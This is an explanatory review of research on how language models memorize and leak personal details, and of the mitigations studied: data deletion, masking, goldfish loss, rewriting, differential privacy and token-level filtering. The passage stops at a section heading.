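In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address only once. They fine-tuned several models on this text, including GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, for up to three passes. Ten times in each pass, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and searched its output for addresses from the training data.

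Suppose the first tenth of the text contains marta.oduya@postbox.example. If the model produces this address at the first check, Borkar and colleagues count it as immediately memorized. If the model still produces it at the second check, they count it as retained. Otherwise, they count it as forgotten.

Now suppose the model doesn't produce Oduya's address at the first check. The next tenth of the training text contains marta.lindqvist@postbox.example but not Oduya's address, yet the model produces Oduya's address at the second check. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. Training on Lindqvist's address probably makes "marta." more likely wherever an address could begin, and even a weak memory of "oduya" may then be enough for the model to complete Oduya's address.

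Assisted cases made up as much as a third of memorization in these experiments. In GPT-2 XL, they were about three times as common as immediate cases late in training. The model also revealed some forgotten addresses again after it trained on text that shared tokens with them. GPT-2 XL revealed less than 0.2% of the addresses at every check, but the scale on the published chart for Llama 3 8B reaches 20% in the third pass.

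To test whether the shared text was responsible, the researchers removed every training sequence containing the names in an assisted address, then retrained the model from the previous check. All but 10 of the 177 assisted addresses stopped coming out. Some would probably have stopped anyway, since in another test that replaced all the text between the two checks with fresh text, four assisted addresses came out in only about 36% of 28 trials. But the name filter changed much less of the text and left just 6% of addresses extractable, so shared names do seem to matter.

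A simple statistical model could also predict fairly well which addresses would come out late. Among addresses with the same first name, it identified 87% of the assisted ones, and 94% of its picks were correct. The most useful predictor was how many two-token sequences an address shared with the newest training text.

Some of these addresses may be guesses. A model that has just trained on john.mccarthy@enron.com might assemble elizabeth.mccarthy@enron.com from parts it has seen. Removing the overlapping text would prevent a guess as well as recall of a memorized address, so the 177 cases can't show which one occurred.

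### Adding other people's addresses

Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned ten versions of GPT-2 XL, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those plus another 10%, and so on. The first tenth of the addresses was therefore in every model's training data. When sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the first model generated 5 of these addresses and the last generated 39. The largest increase reported in the paper is about 7.5 times.

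Across all the groups of addresses, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the same group in 41 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments. With greedy decoding, the number of addresses revealed from the first tenth rose only from 3 to 4.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the dilution found in *Hubble*, where more training data made each detail safer. *Hubble* added general web text, while Borkar and colleagues kept the Wikipedia text the same and added only addresses. A model trained on text full of addresses probably writes addresses more often, which gives each one more chances to appear.

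The same result is encouraging for data minimization. When 90% of the addresses were absent from the training data, the model revealed 5 of the remaining tenth, compared with 39 when all the addresses were present. A filter that removes most addresses may therefore also partly protect the people whose addresses it misses.

### Removing the addresses that leaked

In those ten models, the addresses were chosen at random. Borkar and colleagues then tried removing the addresses that a model had revealed. They ran a fixed set of 25,000 prompts with greedy decoding, deleted from the training data every address the model produced, and fine-tuned the original model again on what was left. The new model didn't produce the deleted addresses, but it did produce others. After four rounds of this, the same prompts produced no addresses.

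The effect was small. At every stage, the model revealed fewer than one in a thousand of the addresses. Those that surfaced only after a deletion had already been close to surfacing. They were about as predictable to the first model as the addresses it revealed, and more predictable than those that never surfaced.

Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also led models to reveal new ones. To check whether this was chance, the researchers trained five more models on the full data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these controls. However, the controls seem to have used the same data in the same order, so they differed only through tiny variations in how the hardware carries out calculations. Deleting addresses probably shifts the remaining text into different training blocks, which is a larger change. Reshuffling the full dataset without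 deleting anything might have revealed new addresses too.

The experiment shows that deleting data can change which people are exposed. It is weaker evidence that deletion makes the remaining people less safe on average, because the prompts eventually produced nothing and the ten-model experiment suggests the opposite.

### The onion effect

The removal experiment followed an earlier one on image classifiers. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They used membership inference to find the images whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect. Most of these were outliers, such as unusual or mislabelled pictures.

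When set to wrongly flag one unseen image in 10,000, the method correctly flagged 1.5% of the training images. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images, and the rate among the other 45,000 was only 0.1%. Deleting the 5,000 and retraining raised the rate among the remaining images from 0.1% to 0.6%, even though the overall rate fell by more than half. The name comes from how removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another.

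Carlini and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect. A second set of models picked out 4,974 of the same 5,000 images, so measurement error was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random images changed almost nothing, which ruled out the smaller dataset as the cause. The effect also remained when they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another collection. This suggests it did not arise because deletion freed up capacity for memorizing other images.

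The researchers' explanation is that an example's exposure depends on its neighbours. They took ten images that had become much easier to detect after the 5,000 deletions. For each one, deleting only the 25 images that most influenced it produced more than half of that increase in detectability. Doing the same for randomly chosen images had a much smaller effect.

Something similar could happen with a clinic's records. If two patients' letters describe the same rare blood disease, a model can learn about the disease from either, so neither letter affects the model much. If one patient has her letter deleted, the other becomes the only example of the disease and the new outlier.

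Random deletion changed little in the image study, although it exposed new addresses in the language model experiment. In the image study, Carlini and colleagues averaged over a very large number of models, which evens out chance changes, while Borkar and colleagues looked for particular addresses in the output of a few language models. Some of the new addresses may therefore reflect chance differences between training runs. The image study is much better controlled, but it tested membership inference, not extraction.

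### Can early details come back?

*Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training, because its models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter. Assisted memorization suggests a weakness in that advice. Suppose a developer places the choir's page early in pretraining, and the finished model doesn't produce Oduya's address. If a federation of choirs then fine-tunes the model on its members' emails, many of them from postbox.example, the model might produce her address even though the federation's data doesn't include it.

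Neither study tested this case. *Hubble* covered only pretraining, and it removed overlapping web documents, which may have included some of the later text most likely to make a forgotten biography recoverable. Borkar and colleagues studied addresses and similar text that came later in the same fine-tuning run, so the models had far less time to forget. They argue that the risk extends to details from pretraining, which is plausible but doesn't follow directly from their experiments.

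Early placement may still help, but a developer can't assume a detail is safe just because one version of the model didn't reveal it. Borkar and colleagues recommend that privacy tests cover data from the whole training history. For the federation, that means testing for details from the original pretraining text as well as for its members' emails.

### Who bears the risk

Average leakage can hide large differences between people. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this for individual patients in seven medical datasets of scans, photographs, electrocardiograms and hospital records. For each dataset, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients and compared how confidently the models handled each record when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. The score for a record is

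Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence among models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other models, and Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

The score is about 0.98 if the two means are three standard deviations apart and about 0.53 if they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If 1% of patients in a dataset score 0.98 and everyone else scores 0.53, the average is still 0.53, which looks close to harmless.

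In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found that the method performed close to chance overall but could detect a few patients almost perfectly. Larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with scores of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to about one in ten with a much larger one, although the models also differed in design and pretraining.

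They then examined the most exposed 1% of records. In emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this group than in the full dataset. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18%. In mammogram data, findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed group as in the full dataset. The most over-represented groups were generally small, which suggests that rarity explains part of the difference.

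These scores apply to attacks by someone who already has at least part of a patient's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same groups are more exposed to other attacks, such as extraction.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) examined what affects patients' exposure, using two sets of chest X-rays. How well a model could identify a patient's sex, age or race from an X-ray barely predicted that patient's exposure. Removing most of this information from the data the classifiers used did not change leakage. Exposure depended instead on how unusual a patient's images were, how large the classifier was and how long it was trained. Hiding demographic labels is therefore unlikely to protect small groups if their records are unusual in other ways.

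Rare records can be more exposed in language models too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mixed ordinary job applications with a small number of examples asking for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit code. They found that memorization increases when such hard examples are rare in an easier dataset.

### What a deletion request should trigger

The GDPR and California's consumer privacy law both give people a right to have their information deleted, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues note. According to Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, companies in practice delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but they don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Any onion effect would therefore appear only in the next model, which trains without that person's details.

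Before releasing that model, a developer should test whether it reveals details about the people still in the training data. Checking only for the deleted details would miss the newly exposed addresses in Borkar and colleagues' experiment. An earlier privacy test of the remaining people isn't enough either, because the dataset has since changed. Carlini and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately expose another person's records by requesting the deletion of carefully chosen ones.

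A useful test would compare several models trained with and without the deleted records, shuffling the data differently each time to separate the effect of deletion from chance. It would use both repeated sampling and greedy decoding, and report results for the most exposed people and for small groups as well as the average. If Marta Lindqvist asks for her address to be deleted, the first people to check are those with similar details, including Marta Oduya.

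None of this justifies refusing Lindqvist's request. Lindqvist has a right to deletion regardless of how it affects Oduya's risk, and in the image experiment removal still reduced overall detection by more than half. If the test shows that Oduya has become more exposed, the developer can also remove her address and test again.

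## Can a model learn from a document without learning the personal details in it?

In recent experiments, models trained on records full of secrets learned most of the coding or medical knowledge in them and revealed few of the secrets. Developers can achieve this by leaving the details out of the loss, training on a rewritten copy of each record, or limiting how much any one record can change the model. Only the last method has a mathematical guarantee for the trained model, but it also tends to reduce capability the most.

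These methods matter most for data such as patient letters or customers' code, where deleting the records would also delete what the developer wants the model to learn.

### Masking text that surprises another model

Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI call their method Surprise Masking. The software masks any text that a second language model, the reference model, predicts poorly. The reference model has not trained on the records, so a random account number is much harder for it to predict than most ordinary text. The method therefore doesn't need a list of the kinds of detail to look for.

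The software divides each record into short, overlapping windows, for example of four tokens. It gives each window a surprise score, which is the average loss under the reference model:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all the text before it),

where n is the number of tokens in the window. If L is at least as high as a chosen threshold τ, the software selects the window. The simplest version masks every token in a selected window. The version in the main experiment masks a token only if it lies in four selected windows.

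Suppose a letter contains Marta Oduya's ten-digit phone number in the middle of a sentence. The reference model gives each ordinary word a probability of 0.5 (a loss of 0.69) and each digit a probability of 0.1 (a loss of 2.30). A window of four words has an average loss of 0.69, and a window of three words and one digit has an average loss of (3 × 0.69 + 2.30)/4, or about 1.1. With a threshold of 1.0, the software selects every window that contains a digit. Each digit lies in four selected windows, so the software masks it. The word just before the number lies in only three, so it stays in the loss. The mask therefore covers only the ten digits, whereas the simplest version would also mask three words on each side.

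This is a form of loss masking, so the digits stay in the text. The software then masks any exact copies of the string in that person's other records.

The method also masks some useful text, because a rare drug's name or an unfamiliar technical term can be as hard for the reference model to predict as a phone number. It can miss personal details that were in the reference model's training data. If that model trained on the choir's public web page, it may predict Oduya's number easily, and the method would then leave the number unmasked. Tyagi and colleagues don't count such details as private. The method therefore suits a company's internal files better than text scraped from the web.

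### Secrets in computer code

In the main experiment, Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 11,250 synthetic chats about a coding library. The library came out after the model's original training data ended, and the model could solve none of the test tasks before fine-tuning. The chats contained 100 invented secrets: usernames, file paths, account IDs and recovery passwords. Each secret appeared in 100 chats.

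To test extraction, the researchers gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of a secret and sampled 128 continuations. They counted the secret as extracted if any continuation was close to the missing part. The results depended on how much of the secrets the software had masked.

| Share of the secrets' tokens masked | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 66.3% |
| 59% | 32.7% |
| 79% | 21.3% |
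| 95% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 2.3% |

At the strongest masking setting, the model reproduced none of the secrets exactly, compared with 54.3% without masking. Masking also preserved coding performance. The model solved 66.9% of the coding tasks within five attempts, up from 60.6%, but that difference is too small relative to the variation between training runs to show an improvement.

Masking the same number of tokens at random left extraction at 66–80%. OpenAI's Privacy Filter preserved coding performance but did little to prevent extraction. Dropping every chat that contained a surprising token protected privacy about as well as masking those tokens, with 2% of secrets extracted, but the model then solved only 28% of the tasks. Just 293 chats remained, and the model trained on them about 77 times instead of twice. That comparison comes from a single run, but it shows how much performance can be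 lost by deleting whole records.

Surprise Masking can also suppress clues that filters for identifiers aren't designed to detect. In another test, each of ten invented programmers had a harmless habit, such as ending every line with an unnecessary semicolon. Such habits can help identify who wrote a piece of code. The fine-tuned model showed the habits in 23.6% of tasks without masking, 23.9% with the Privacy Filter and 1.3% with Surprise Masking.

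Code is a favourable setting because random strings stand out in it. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen piece of private text scored as more surprising than a randomly chosen piece of other text, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The result was 0.88 for the secrets in code, 0.66 for PIIBench, which covers many kinds of text, and 0.53 for documents in which a written policy defined what was private. A diagnosis in plain words may not score as surprising at all.

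All the secrets were synthetic, and each appeared far more often than most real ones would. This repetition made extraction common enough to compare the methods, so the 66.3% figure does not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning leaks a secret.

### Goldfish loss

Surprise Masking is designed to choose the right tokens to mask. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced goldfish loss, which masks a fixed share of all tokens, such as one in four, without looking for personal details. This is meant to leave the model with gaps in any long passage it might otherwise memorize.

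The software has to mask the same tokens each time a passage appears. If it chose them at random each time, the model would eventually train on every token of a repeated passage. Goldfish instead uses a hash function to turn the 13 tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1, and masks the token at that position if the number is below 1/k. With k = 4, it masks about a quarter of the tokens.

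Masking tokens reduces verbatim reproduction more in longer passages. If a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.999, it has a 77% chance of reproducing 256 tokens without an error. Suppose Goldfish masks a third of the tokens, and the model predicts each of those with a probability of 0.95 using patterns learned from other text. The chance of reproducing n tokens is then 0.999^(2n/3) × 0.95^(n/3), which is about 1% for 256 tokens. For 16 tokens, masking lowers the chance only from 98% to 75%.

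Hans and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-weight model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish. Goldfish gave larger models similar protection in later tests. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that it kept an 8-billion-weight model from reproducing books after 128 exposures, even though it masked only 2% of tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that in models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, Goldfish reduced exact copying to about the level for text outside the test's training set. Copying rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had already memorized some of the masked tokens during pretraining.

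Goldfish is much less suited to protecting phone numbers. With k = 4, it has about a 6% chance of masking none of the ten digits. If it masks two, a model that has memorized the other eight still has a one-in-100 chance of guessing both.

Repeated numbers are a bigger problem. If a newsletter, a concert programme and a parish website print Oduya's number in different sentences, the 13 tokens before a given digit will usually differ. The chance that Goldfish masks that digit on all three pages is then only 1 in 64, so the model will probably train on every digit somewhere. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for near-copies in general. They also found that Goldfish models could paraphrase their training text. With k = 4, the better of two membership inference methods still flagged 88.5% of the training passages while wrongly flagging one unseen passage in a thousand, compared with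 99.75% for ordinary training.

The studies disagree about how much Goldfish impairs learning. Hans and colleagues found no systematic loss on standard benchmarks, although a model needed about a third more training text to make up for the masked tokens. In the coding-style test by Tyagi and colleagues, the share of tasks solved fell from 35% to 17% when Goldfish masked a third of the tokens, and to 8% when it masked half. These heavier masks may explain part of the difference. The model was also learning an unfamiliar library from a few thousand examples, so if the mask always hid a function's name, the model had little other text to learn it from.

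### Rewriting the records

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of these approaches. The researchers used software to generate 5,000 records of imaginary patients, each with a name, address, Social Security number, list of conditions and list of medications. They also made 100 canary records in the same format, each ending with a newly invented drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", which served as the secret. Twenty of the canaries appeared once, and four other groups of 20 appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times, which brought the training set to 7,340 records.

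They fine-tuned two models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B-Base (an open model with 4 billion weights), on several versions of these records. In one version, the Privacy Filter had replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders. In two others, a language model had rewritten every record, using a different prompt for each version. The ordinary prompt asked it to paraphrase the record and keep every medical fact. The privacy-aware prompt asked it to replace anything rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible invention and to leave common medical information alone. They also trained on the original records with Goldfish and with differential privacy.

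To measure privacy, they gave each model a canary record up to the secret drug name, then compared the probability the model assigned to the true name with those it assigned to 6,300 similar invented names. The table shows how often the true name ranked first. GPT-5.5 did the rewriting in both versions shown.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86% | 73% |
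| Scrubbing with the Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 53% | 37% |
| Ordinary rewriting | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | 5% | 1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

The capability tests measured how well each model predicted unseen patient records and the last medication in each one. Ordinary fine-tuning did best. Goldfish also did well, while differential privacy did worse than most of the other methods. Privacy-aware rewriting came close to ordinary fine-tuning and offered the best balance of privacy and capability among the methods tested.

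Scrubbing did badly largely because the secrets were invented drug names, which the Privacy Filter left in place because it has no label for medications. The result shows that removing a patient's identifiers doesn't stop a model from memorizing the rest of the record. Someone who already knows most of a patient's history could use such a model to fill in the missing item. The result doesn't show that the filter fails to protect phone numbers.

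The researchers also asked the models which drug a named patient had been prescribed, but the question included the drug's first letter. A model trained on scrubbed records might produce the right invented drug name from that letter alone. Asking the same question about a different patient would have helped show whether the model was relying on the letter or had linked the drug to the patient.

With most methods, training on more copies of a record made the model more likely to generate the drug name in it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen model had a 16% chance of generating the name with one copy and a 99% chance with 64. With scrubbing, the chance rose from 7% to 94%. With Goldfish, it levelled off at 30–40%, because Goldfish masks the same tokens in every identical copy. After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger gpt-oss-20b had about a one-in-37,000 chance with one copy and a 69% chance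 with 64.

### What a rewriter can miss or invent

Privacy-aware rewriting protected most canaries almost completely, but it left a few exposed. In the Qwen model, one canary with 16 copies had a 0.5% chance of appearing in a single attempt, which is about a 47% chance over 128 attempts. The next most exposed canary in that group had a chance of about one in 100 billion. This may be partly because the rewriter handled each copy separately, so every copy was another chance to leave the secret in. Removing duplicates before rewriting would avoid this.

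Ordinary rewriting usually isn't meant to remove secrets, and in a published example the rewritten text still contained the patient's name, Social Security number and invented drug. The lower scores for rewriting in the table may be partly due to the test, because the prompts used each record's original wording and the model had trained on a paraphrase.

A stronger rewriting model generally gave better privacy. When the small Qwen3.5-4B did the privacy-aware rewriting instead of GPT-5.5, the secret ranked first for 24% of canaries in one fine-tuned model and 6% in the other. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 score the rewritten records for privacy and quality. The privacy scores closely matched the later leakage measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The quality scores did not predict capability, and the correlation was negative, at −0.64. A developer could therefore use a language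 model to screen rewritten records for privacy, but would still have to train a model on them to find out how useful they are.

Rewriting can also introduce false information. In the published example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's heart bypass to a different procedure, and the small Qwen model changed a miscarriage to an ectopic pregnancy. Such changes help disguise the patient but break the connections between conditions and treatments that a medical model is supposed to learn. The capability tests measured how well models predicted similar synthetic records and did not check whether the models gave correct medical advice.

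All these results come from one dataset of synthetic patients, with one training run per method, and the secrets were all of one kind. A rewriter may notice a strange drug name but miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

### Differentially private training

With differential privacy, the developer trains on the original records but limits and obscures the effect that an unusual record can have on the model. In ordinary training, that effect can be large, because the software calculates how each example would change the weights, averages these changes over a batch, and applies the result.

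1. The software calculates a separate change gᵢ for each example.
2. It shrinks any change whose overall size is greater than a limit C, multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). If C is 1 and a record calls for a change of size 5, the software cuts it to a fifth. This step is called clipping.
3. It adds the clipped changes together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the size of the batch.

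The noise can hide what a single example contributes. The model still learns a pattern that appears in thousands of examples, because their contributions point in the same direction and add up. This is why the method works better with very large batches.

For two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible results S, the guarantee in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) is

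Pr(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the example would make no difference. At ε = 2, it can make a result at most about 7.4 times as probable, and at ε = 8, about 3,000 times, plus δ in each case. The guarantee also covers anything that someone later does with the model, including prompting it, as long as they don't use the private data again.

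Suppose a model not trained on the choir's page has a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving Oduya's number in answer to a question. If the developer adds the page as one example, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance stays below one in a billion. The settings that Zhao and colleagues used, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, would allow a chance of up to about one in 97,000. The real chance can be far below the limit. In their experiment, the chance of generating a secret stayed below one in 100 billion, even with 64 copies.

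The noise makes a useful fact as hard to learn as a private one that is equally rare. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts about fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had trained on 900 times in total. The dataset was small, and a larger one would allow the same privacy guarantee with less noise relative to the batch.

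### VaultGemma

Google has used differential privacy to pretrain a whole language model. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2. Each update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

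"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" reports a memorization test on about a million training passages. The model was given the first 50 tokens of each passage, and its output was compared with the next 50. None of the outputs was an exact or near copy. The earlier Gemma models were all trained without differential privacy, and each reproduced some passages in the same test.

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B answered 40% correctly. Google puts its overall performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma also makes more false statements. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles about AI, an automatic check found support for 43% of VaultGemma's claims and 52% of Gemma 3's.

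At its release in September 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Sinha (2026) still used it in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that the method works at production scale. No larger model trained this way from scratch appears to have come out by December 2026.

### One sequence or one person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects each training sequence, not each person. Google's blog post *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) explains that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

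Under the definition, the guarantee weakens quickly when a detail appears more than once. Removing the copies one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step, so for m copies it grows to e^(mε), plus a larger allowance for δ. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. If seven sequences contain Oduya's number, the one-in-ten-billion chance from before could rise to about one in 7,000. With ten sequences, it could rise to almost 6%. These are upper limits, and the actual chances may be lower, but a limit of almost 6% guarantees her little protection.

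A test of repeated text suggests that this matters in practice. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested models on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has about twice as many weights. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

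This doesn't contradict Google's result, because Google sampled passages at random and most of those probably occurred only once. But Diwan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they didn't test comparable passages from outside it, so the model may have predicted some completions without having memorized them. They also prompted the model for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, which they say is not reliable evidence of memorization.

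### What each method guarantees

Surprise Masking, Goldfish and rewriting come with no guarantee about what the trained model will reveal, so the evidence for them comes from tests. Tyagi and colleagues do prove a limit on what the mask can miss, for the simplest version of their method. If the software leaves a whole ten-digit number unmasked at a threshold of 1.0, every four-token window in it must have a total log probability of at least −4. Three overlapping windows cover the ten digits, so the number's probability under the reference model must be at least e^−12, or about one in 163,000. A random number has a probability of one in ten billion, so the software must mask at least part of it.

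That result does not apply to the version in the main experiment, which requires four selected windows. It also does not limit what the model learns, because the model still processes the masked digits as context for later text and may train on an unmasked copy elsewhere.

Tests can miss kinds of memorization that the testers didn't look for. A test of a million random passages found no memorization in VaultGemma, but the test of repeated passages suggested there was some. Scrubbing would have looked much better in Zhao and colleagues' test if the secrets had been phone numbers. A developer who relies on masking or rewriting therefore needs to test several kinds of personal detail, including repeated details and facts that aren't identifiers.

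Differential privacy avoids this dependence on tests, but only for the data and the unit it covers. If a developer uses it only for fine-tuning, details from ordinary pretraining remain unprotected. A clinic could make its guarantee more meaningful by treating all of a patient's letters as one unit, which would limit their combined influence on the model. Sinha and McKenna recommend this kind of guarantee when developers can match data to individual users. Matching web pages to individuals is much harder, because a developer would have to work out which pages mention the same person.

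## What does minimization cost in capability?

Deleting a phone number barely reduces a model's capability, because the model learns very little from the digits that it can use elsewhere. The loss is greater when a filter also removes the text around the number. Knowledge about people declines most, since a filter that removes every name removes those of politicians and novelists along with those of private individuals.

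### Deleting a number or dropping its page

Removing exact duplicates reduces capability the least, and in tests by Lee and colleagues it even improved the model. Deleting single details has the next smallest effect. If a hypothetical page of 1,000 tokens contains a ten-token phone number, deleting the number removes 1% of the page, while dropping the page also removes the other 990 tokens. In a hypothetical corpus of a billion pages of that length, 5% of them with such a number, deleting the numbers would remove 0.05% of the text and dropping the pages would remove 5%. If the filter mistakes a ten-token part number for a phone number, deleting it removes ten tokens unnecessarily, while dropping the page removes 1,000.

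The loss in capability depends on what the model would have learned from the removed tokens, as well as on how many there are. Learning Marta Oduya's number only makes a model better at predicting other copies of that number. The other 990 tokens might explain how to tune a piano, which would help the model predict other pages about pianos.

Developers can combine masking personal details with dropping whole documents. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes pattern rules for finding email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If the rules found five or fewer in a document, the developers replaced each one with a placeholder. They dropped documents with six or more, because such pages probably contain other personal details. In 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, they edited 0.02% of documents and dropped 0.001%. Changes that small can hardly affect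 a model's capability. But the figures cover only what the patterns matched, and a filter for names or diagnoses would affect far more pages.

### Filtering out a whole subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing tokens with removing documents as ways to keep dangerous abilities out of a model. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in, aiming to remove medical ability and keep everything else, including closely related knowledge of biology.

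To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They found 600 features related to medicine in a Google model, and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights, to reproduce these labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 score on test pages was 0.89.

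Models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights were trained on educational web pages. Some trained without the medical documents. Others trained with medical tokens masked from the loss, or both masked and replaced with a placeholder. At 521 million weights, masking or replacing tokens damaged the models' biology capability less than dropping documents did, for the same damage to their medical capability.

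The effect on medicine grew with scale. Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as the filtered models did. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the largest model with placeholders, and about 1/30 of that used to train the largest model without medical documents. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-science subjects.

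Stricter settings, which removed more text, lowered performance on everything. Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective, and so did starting it late in training.

The missing ability was also fairly hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had gone through unlearning. When the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered other requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

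### How much of this applies to personal details

This experiment removed medical knowledge, not facts about people. Medical knowledge is spread across many pages, so missing one page restores little of it. But a single missed page with Oduya's number contains the whole number, and that may be enough for a model to memorize it. The 7,000-fold figure therefore doesn't show how well a filter would protect her. It also doesn't show that filters protect people better as models grow, because larger models memorize more of what the filter misses.

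The results on timing may not apply to personal details either. Filtering that started late in training left much of the medical ability intact, whereas the *Hubble* models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, possibly because later text reinforces medical knowledge but not an isolated biography. A developer who can filter only part of the data for personal details should probably start with the data used last in training.

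The advantage of removing tokens instead of whole documents should carry over to private details, since it comes from keeping the useful text around the removed tokens. The damage to neighbouring subjects, such as biology when medicine is filtered, probably carries over too. The neighbours of private details include business addresses and the lives of public figures.

### Why rare examples can be worth memorizing

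There is also a theoretical reason to expect some loss of capability. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups of similar cases, most of them rare. Some groups have only one example in the training data, and a model can often get cases from such a group right only by memorizing that example.

Suppose a clinic trains a diagnostic model on 10,000 patient letters, and two of them describe combinations of symptoms that appear in no other letter. One patient has a rare disease that affects one in 10,000 people. The other has a coincidence of ailments that will occur again in one patient in ten million. Memorizing the first letter will help the model diagnose future patients, but memorizing the second is almost useless. Because each combination appears only once, the training data doesn't show which letter is the useful one. To be as accurate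 as possible, the model has to memorize both, even though memorizing the second exposes a patient for almost no benefit.

Feldman proves a lower limit on the cost of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong),

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here n is the number of training examples, α is how common a group is, and E is the average over groups. In effect, τ is the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in the training data. If such groups tend to make up about 1/n of all cases, each one the model fails to learn lowers accuracy by about 1/n. In Feldman's numerical example, about 17% of the 50,000 training examples are the only ones from their group. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

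### Whether the argument covers phone numbers

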